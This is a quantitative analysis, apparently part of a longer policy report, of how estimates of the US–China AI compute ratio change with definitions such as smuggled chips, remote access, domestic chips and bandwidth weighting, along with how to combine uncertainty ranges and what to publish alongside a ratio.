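ChinaTalk's inventory can produce most of the ratios in the first table. Its four parts, in millions of H100e, are 0.46 for legal imports, 0.45 for smuggled chips, 0.90 for domestic chips and 1.03 for remote access. The American total here starts at the 16 million H100e that American cloud companies own. Rows that include remote access subtract the rented chips from that total, on the simplifying assumption that those companies own all of them.

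| What is counted | China (million) | United States (million) | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Chinese companies can use | 2.84 | 15.0 | 5.3 |
| Without remote access | 1.82 | 16.0 | 8.8 |
| Without smuggled chips as well | 1.36 | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| Domestic chips only | 0.90 | 16.0 | 18 |
| Legal and domestic chips, by memory bandwidth | 3.2 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Legal and domestic chips, for training | 1.01 | 16.0 | 16 |
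| Everything Chinese companies can use, by memory bandwidth | 4.8 | 14.3 | 3.0 |
| Domestic chips only, for training | 0.55 | 16.0 | 29 |

Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates mostly agree about the chips, although Chinese companies' share is just over 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data and ChinaTalk's figure is 14%. Leaving the smaller Chinese designers out of the third row, as Epoch AI does, reduces China's total to 1.16 million, or 5.8% of the world's.

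Epoch AI's summary of its smuggling research describes 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total compute. That share is right for chips in mainland China, but it falls to about a fifth if the total includes compute accessed remotely.

Weighting chips by memory bandwidth instead of peak arithmetic changes the H20 total most. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 0.22 million H100s by peak arithmetic and 1.8 million by bandwidth. Huawei's chips rise from 0.70 to 0.92 million and the other legal imports from 0.24 to 0.33 million. Chips from the smaller Chinese designers stay at 0.20 million because bandwidth data is lacking, so their figure is probably too low.

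The American total barely changes when chips are compared by bandwidth instead of arithmetic. A B200's lead over an H100 is about the same by either measure, and Epoch AI's world total for bandwidth is equivalent to 20 to 22 million H100s, close to the total by arithmetic. After China's chips are subtracted from both world totals, the American total of 16 million by arithmetic becomes 14.4 to 16.1 million by bandwidth. The table uses the midpoint of that range.

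The lead of 4.7 therefore applies to work that depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth, such as decoding small batches. On Epoch AI's agentic workloads, where a GB300 is worth 25 H100s, the United States would gain far more than it does here.

The training calculation has to return to peak arithmetic, because applying a training discount to the bandwidth totals would not describe any real job. Halving the weights of the 910B and 910C, as evidence from training runs suggests, removes 0.35 million H100e from the Chinese total. If half of the American total were Blackwells that also achieved 30% instead of 40%, that total would drop to 14 million and the American lead would fall from 16 times to 14 times.

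### Which choices matter most

| Choice | Ratio before and after | Change | Definition or fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only domestic chips instead of everything usable | 5.3 → 18 | 3.4× | Definition |
| Weight by bandwidth instead of arithmetic | 11.8 → 4.7 | 2.5× | Definition |
| Count Blackwell's full 4-bit speed (2026 flow) | 21 → 49 | 2.3× | Both |
| Leave out remote access | 5.3 → 8.8 | 1.7× | Definition |
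| Leave out smuggled chips | 8.8 → 11.8 | 1.3× | Definition |
| Halve Huawei's weights for training | 11.8 → 16 | 1.3× | Fact, once the job is training |
| Use 2026 flow instead of stock, domestic chips only | 18 → 21 | 1.2× | Definition |
| Use Epoch AI's smuggling median instead of ChinaTalk's | 8.8 → 7.9 | 1.1× | Fact |
| Count American chips by location instead of ownership | 8.8 → 7.9 | 1.1× | Definition |

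The ranking of these factors depends partly on whether the ratio compares total compute or compute added in a given year. Smuggling has little effect on the ratio of total compute, but including it lowers IFP's US–China ratio for compute added in 2026 from 31 to 11.7.

Flow ratios tend to be much higher than stock ratios, but the table suggests that the difference in time period explains only a small part of the gap. Most published flow figures leave out imported and rented chips, and excluding those chips from the stock is enough to raise its ratio to 18.

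Epoch AI's study of Huawei has an even bigger jump of this kind. Its 2026 ratio of Nvidia's computing power to Huawei's rises from 26 to 1 if Huawei can use stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory to almost 200 to 1 if it can use only Chinese HBM. In the second case, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Measured by memory bandwidth instead, the ratio is 71 to 1, slightly below the HBM ratio because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's.

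Somala and Bye's short explanation for the 26-fold gap is that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance. The seventh comes from comparing a 950 with a B300 at 4 bits, but the totals use 8 bits, at which a B300 is only 4.5 times as fast. The multiplication still gives roughly 26 because Nvidia's total includes the much faster Rubin, which brings its average chip to 6.6 times the performance of Huawei's at 8 bits.

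Two analysts could agree on every chip in China, publish US–China ratios of 5.3 and 18, and both be right if they define the ratio differently. Better evidence can't resolve that difference, but shipment data will mostly settle the factual question of whether Huawei's 2026 output is nearer to the 420,000 H100e implied by IFP's two forecasts or to Epoch AI's 880,000.

Published ratios differ on remote access because sources disagree about whether to include it, and because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of it there is. Varying only remote access across ChinaTalk's range would move the US lead from 5.3 to anywhere between 3.9 and 6.4. Varying only smuggling would give a lead between 4.0 and 5.8, and varying only legal imports would change it by just a few percent.

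### Combining the ranges

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for China's total. Like its range for smuggling, this is roughly the range you get by adding the low ends of the separate ranges together and the high ends together.

| Part | Low (million) | Central (million) | High (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.19 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
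| Domestic chips | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Remote access | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| Total, adding the ends | 1.75 | 2.84 | 4.82 |
| Total, if the errors are independent | 2.2 | 2.84 | 4.0 |

If each range covers the middle 90% of possibilities, each part has a 5% chance of falling below its low end. If the four estimates are independent, the chance that all of them fall that low is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. A total below 1.75 million is therefore far less likely than the 5% chance of falling below the low end of a 90% range.

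A common approximation for independent errors is to square the distance from each central estimate to its low end, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.07² + 0.26² + 0.34² + 0.43²) = 0.61 million

Subtracting this from 2.84 million gives a low end of 2.2 million. The same calculation for the high ends gives 1.20 million, which added to 2.84 million makes a high end of 4.0 million. This range is about 40% narrower than ChinaTalk's, though it is approximate because the ranges behind it are lopsided. With the American total held at 15 million, the US lead would be between 3.7 and 6.8 times, compared with 3.1 to 8.6 times when the low ends and the high ends are simply added up.

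The errors are partly correlated. If ChinaTalk's weight for the B200 is too high, both the smuggled and the remote totals are too high, which widens the range. Other errors offset each other. A chip that investigators think was smuggled into China may instead be in a Malaysian data center serving Chinese customers, which would make the smuggled total too high and the remote total too low.

Extreme values are still useful for testing a conclusion. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's compute output in 2026 reaches only 6% of Nvidia's even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, so Huawei is far behind in output even in that very unlikely case.

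### What to publish with a ratio

A ratio is hard to interpret without the two totals behind it, because readers can't adjust it for the chips it leaves out. Each total needs a date, or a period if it is a flow, and should specify whether chips are counted by location, ownership or use. The publisher should also say whether the totals include smuggled chips and chips from smaller designers. Figures in H100-equivalents should state the numerical precision and whether they are peak or adjusted. If they are adjusted, the publisher should say for which job and whether the American total got the same adjustment. A forecast should list its assumptions about exports and smuggling next to the result, since changing them shifted IFP's estimate from 31 to 1 in America's favor to a small Chinese lead.

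For ChinaTalk's inventory, a complete statement could be quite short:

In early 2026, Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in mainland China, measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic. This total includes 0.45 million H100e of smuggled chips and excludes chips rented abroad. American cloud companies owned about 16 million H100e worldwide on the same measure. The ratio is about 9 to 1, or between 6 to 1 and 12 to 1 allowing for independent errors in the Chinese total. Neither side's figure is adjusted for utilization.
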